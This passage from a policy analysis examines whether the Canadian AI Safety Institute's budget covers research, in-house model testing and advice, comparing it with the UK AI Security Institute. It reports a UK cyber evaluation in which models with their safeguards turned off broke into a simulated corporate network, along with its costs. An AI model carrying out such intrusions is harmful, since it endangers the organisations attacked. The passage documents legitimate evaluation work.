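Computing is a bigger worry, and most of the money for it comes from outside CAISI's budget. Nicolas Papernot, who co-directs the CIFAR programme, said in a webinar in early 2025 that the C$2 billion for computing in Budget 2024 "is really just keeping us afloat". In April 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, suggested in *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI* that the new institute get privileged access to Canadian computing capacity. If academics run short of computing, the remedy is more likely to be a share of the C$2 billion than a larger grant budget at CIFAR.

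Academic researchers can do a lot without special access to models, because some developers publish their models' weights, the files needed to run and modify a model. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. That lag is tolerable for most research on how models work, but it is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know what a new model can do before its release.

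### Testing frontier models in-house

The budget is much tighter for testing inside government. CIFAR gets C$5.4 million of the C$10 million a year, which leaves C$4.6 million for in-house work. If an employee costs C$150,000 to C$200,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, that would pay for 23 to 30 people, with nothing left for computing.

The cost per employee is an assumption, not a CAISI figure. The calculation also assumes that the government spreads the money evenly over five years and spends all of the C$4.6 million on staff. Any spending on computing, contractors or travel would reduce the number of employees the budget could support.

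The second C$50 million could change the result a lot, depending on how the government divides it. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that this money is additional and lasts five years, but neither is certain. The larger amounts would apply only while the two funding periods overlap.

| In-house money per year | Staff at C$200,000 each | Staff at C$150,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| C$4.6 million (first C$50 million only) | 23 | 30 |
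| C$9.2 million (second sum divided like the first) | 46 | 61 |
| C$14.6 million (all of the second sum spent in-house) | 73 | 97 |

There seems to be no official headcount for CAISI to check these estimates against. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes a "dedicated office" and 13 NRC projects but doesn't give staff numbers for either. The NRC may also assign staff it pays from its own budget, so more people could be working on CAISI projects than CAISI's funding would cover.

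UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, more than three times as many as CAISI could employ on C$4.6 million. At the Canadian rates assumed here, 100 people would cost C$15 million to C$20 million a year, well above CAISI's whole annual budget. But UK AISI is a demanding benchmark because its testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). A smaller team could still do useful work.

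#### What a test costs

A British cybersecurity test from December 2026 gives some idea of what the money is spent on. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. Two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards turned off broke into it in every completed run.

Running the models cost very little. The median cost per run was US$168 for GPT-6.2 Astra over 12 runs and US$429 for GPT-6 Astra over 11, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Multiplying each median by the number of runs gives a total of about US$6,700, or C$9,200. This is a rough estimate, because a median can differ from the mean and the total leaves out unfinished runs and an older model's failed attempts.

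Building the test took much more effort. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin does not give the size of UK AISI's team or the firm's fee. But at the assumed Canadian rates, a single employee would cost C$62,500 to C$83,000 over five months, roughly seven to nine times the estimated cost of running the models. The real team was presumably larger, so people were probably the main expense.

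Tests are also a recurring expense. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected its test network "to hold for a lot longer". Once models solve a test every time, the institute can no longer use it to tell which of them is more capable, and needs a harder one. If a Canadian team built one good test and then moved on to another subject, that test would soon be obsolete.

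Some models from other companies also cost little to use. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives UK AISI's costs for another cybersecurity test, in which a model processes 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The test cost about US$85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and US$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model.

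These figures cover only the use of finished models in one field, so they don't show that a testing institute needs little computing. Research on safeguards or alignment can require training and modifying models, which is much more expensive. UK AISI's budget is also far larger than its staff alone could plausibly cost, which suggests a large total computing bill. CAISI could probably afford many tests of this kind, but it would have trouble paying for both a large testing team and a serious computing budget.

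#### Access to the models

Money does not guarantee access to unreleased models. Constantin reported that UK AISI had four days in mid-November, shortly before the launch, to test an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Only OpenAI could provide that version, which ran without its cyber safeguards. With so little time, the institute also needed trained staff and a finished test before the model arrived.

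Eight developers agreed in November 2023 to let UK AISI check models before release, but even UK AISI struggled to get access, Hemmadi reported a year later. It now advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits. When CAISI launched, the Canadian government had not decided whether to ask for pre-release access. CAISI has since signed its agreement with Cohere, which helps it test a Canadian company's models but does not give it access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

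Leading developers have also pushed the institutes to work together so that developers don't have to submit their models to each one. They might therefore be reluctant to let CAISI repeat a British test, whatever CAISI's budget. CAISI would have a stronger case if it offered expertise that the British team lacked, as it did in the network's tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

### Advising government

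Advice is the least expensive of the three jobs. It takes people who understand both the research and how government works, but almost no computing. Advisers need access to test results, some of them secret, more than to the models themselves. At the assumed rates, an office of ten would cost C$1.5 million to C$2 million a year. That is less than half of the in-house money, but it would leave only 13 to 20 people for the NRC's work.

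The harder problem is whether anyone in government will act on the institute's advice. Cass-Beggs proposed a central body to turn its research into policy on national security, privacy, competition and foreign affairs as well as innovation. The body would be separate from CAISI and would presumably need its own budget. After the launch, *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (da Mota and Cass-Beggs, 2024) still asked whether CAISI would do enough policy and governance work.

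Yoshua Bengio also wanted an AI law, which a larger CAISI could not provide. In 2024 he urged a parliamentary committee to put one in place immediately, even an imperfect one, according to iNFOnews. The government's AI bill lapsed in January 2025. CAISI is not a regulator, so it can only warn ministers about a dangerous model.

### The case for a larger budget

The CIGI researchers criticise CAISI's priorities and its link to policy, but they don't say in either article that C$50 million is too little. According to Hemmadi, Bengio said at the launch that the institute would "certainly help our research ecosystem". Catherine Régis, the CIFAR programme's other co-director, came closest to complaining about money, but she was talking about the gap between public and private spending. The arguments based on the British budget, the small in-house share and the 2029 end date are therefore inferences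 from the figures.

#### The gap with the UK

The UK's planned budget is about eleven times Canada's. If Canada wants to judge frontier models for itself, this gap is strong evidence that CAISI has too little money.

CAISI's smaller budget is weaker evidence of underfunding if Canada is content to share the work. On 13 October 2026, Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their 2024 AI security partnership. They will exchange information on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and work together on technical standards. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) presents this as a combination of Canadian research and British testing expertise. Under that division of labour, it makes sense for CAISI to spend more than half its budget on outside research.

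But the commitments are fairly weak. The two governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the statement specifies no funding. It also does not promise Canada the results of every British test. CAISI would still need enough skilled staff to judge the results it received and to test for problems that matter more in Canada than in Britain. Some of the 23 to 30 people could do this, but they could not replace UK AISI if it stopped sharing.

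#### The small in-house share

CAISI's in-house budget also has to cover many subjects. With ten people in the policy office, the remaining 13 to 20 would average one to one and a half people for each of the NRC's 13 projects. The NRC's own employees may add to this, and some projects will be short, but teams of that size seem unlikely to keep up with frontier models.

One answer is that Canada doesn't need to build everything inside government. In BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy*, Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who specialises in AI, said that CAISI was "leveraging a lot of what we already have in place". CIFAR's Elissa Strome argued in the same article that Canada's existing researchers and past investments gave it a chance to have "an outsized impact". CIFAR receives most of the money, so Strome is not neutral, but her argument is sound for research. It is less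 convincing for testing, because a professor with a one-year grant cannot set aside all other work when a developer offers four days with an unreleased model.

Relying on existing researchers also makes CAISI dependent on other programmes to keep them in Canada. In July 2025 Amii, Mila, the Vector Institute and CIFAR asked the government for C$434 million, warning that researchers and their ideas were moving abroad. Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, breaks the request down:

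| Part of the request | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Research chairs, extended to 2036 | 186 |
| Commercialization and adoption of AI | 108 |
| Venture fund for scientists' start-ups | 75 |
| Administration and operations | 65 |
| Total | 434 |

The four parts add up to the full amount, so the request included no separate sum for safety. It is not evidence that the institutes asked for more CAISI funding. Some of the chair money could still have supported safety research, since Papernot and Régis both hold chairs under the same programme.

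The government did not grant the request in Budget 2025. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the June 2026 strategy included about 70 more research appointments under the chairs programme and C$130 million for commercialization. The new appointments should help CAISI if enough of them go to safety researchers, but McLauchlan does not mention a quota for them.

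CAISI could also make its money go further by narrowing its research agenda. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs want it to focus on the most severe global risks, such as misuse of advanced AI or loss of control over it. Melika Carroll of Cohere told Hemmadi before the launch that CAISI should concentrate on "real-world risk and applications", with tests for problems that customers care about, such as privacy and bias. CAISI could probably do a decent job of either on its present budget, but doing both well would be much harder.

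#### Safety's share of AI spending

CAISI gets only about 2% of new federal AI money, and its funding is far smaller still relative to private spending. Lowey notes that Amazon expected to invest around US$25 billion a quarter in 2025, most of it in AI. At that rate, Amazon would spend the equivalent of CIFAR's C$27 million in under two hours. Régis called the gap between private AI development and public safety research "certainly a challenge" and said it would grow if governments did not invest.

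This comparison supports spending more but does little to show how much. Amazon would also spend UK AISI's £60 million in about seven hours, so no plausible public budget would close the gap. Papernot suggested using the research to reduce costs. Cryptographic methods, for example, could shift the cost of testing a system for a given property from the public to the developer.

The 2% figure also leaves out federal safety money that does not go to CAISI. In September 2026 the government announced C$150 million for LawZero, a Montréal non-profit founded by Bengio that is developing a new kind of AI model (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). That is three times the size of either CAISI envelope. If it comes on top of the C$2.3 billion that Riehl counted in the strategy, safety research gets about 8% of the combined total. The LawZero investment considerably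 weakens the claim that Canada neglects safety research, but it does much less to solve CAISI's testing problem, because building a safer model is a different job from checking companies' models for the government.

#### The end date

The first C$50 million runs out in March 2029, and the deadline already affects what CAISI can fund. To finish within CIFAR's agreement, a three-year Solution Network had to start by the end of March 2026, and a two-year one has to start by the end of March 2027. After that, CIFAR can offer only shorter projects unless ISED extends the agreement or signs a new one.

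Hiring is also a problem because someone who joins CAISI in early 2027 can count on only about two years of funding from the first envelope, while private AI companies are competing for the same people. Cass-Beggs had recommended flexible administration so that the institute could "attract and retain the right people", but flexible rules are of limited use without money for long contracts.

The 2026 expansion could largely solve the problem of short-term funding. If the second C$50 million is additional and lasts until 2031, CAISI can offer longer grants and contracts now. If the government wants it spent by March 2029, CAISI will have more money for a short time and then a larger shortfall when it runs out. Because CAISI has to keep experienced testers, C$10 million a year with no end date could well be more useful to it than C$20 million a year for two or three years.
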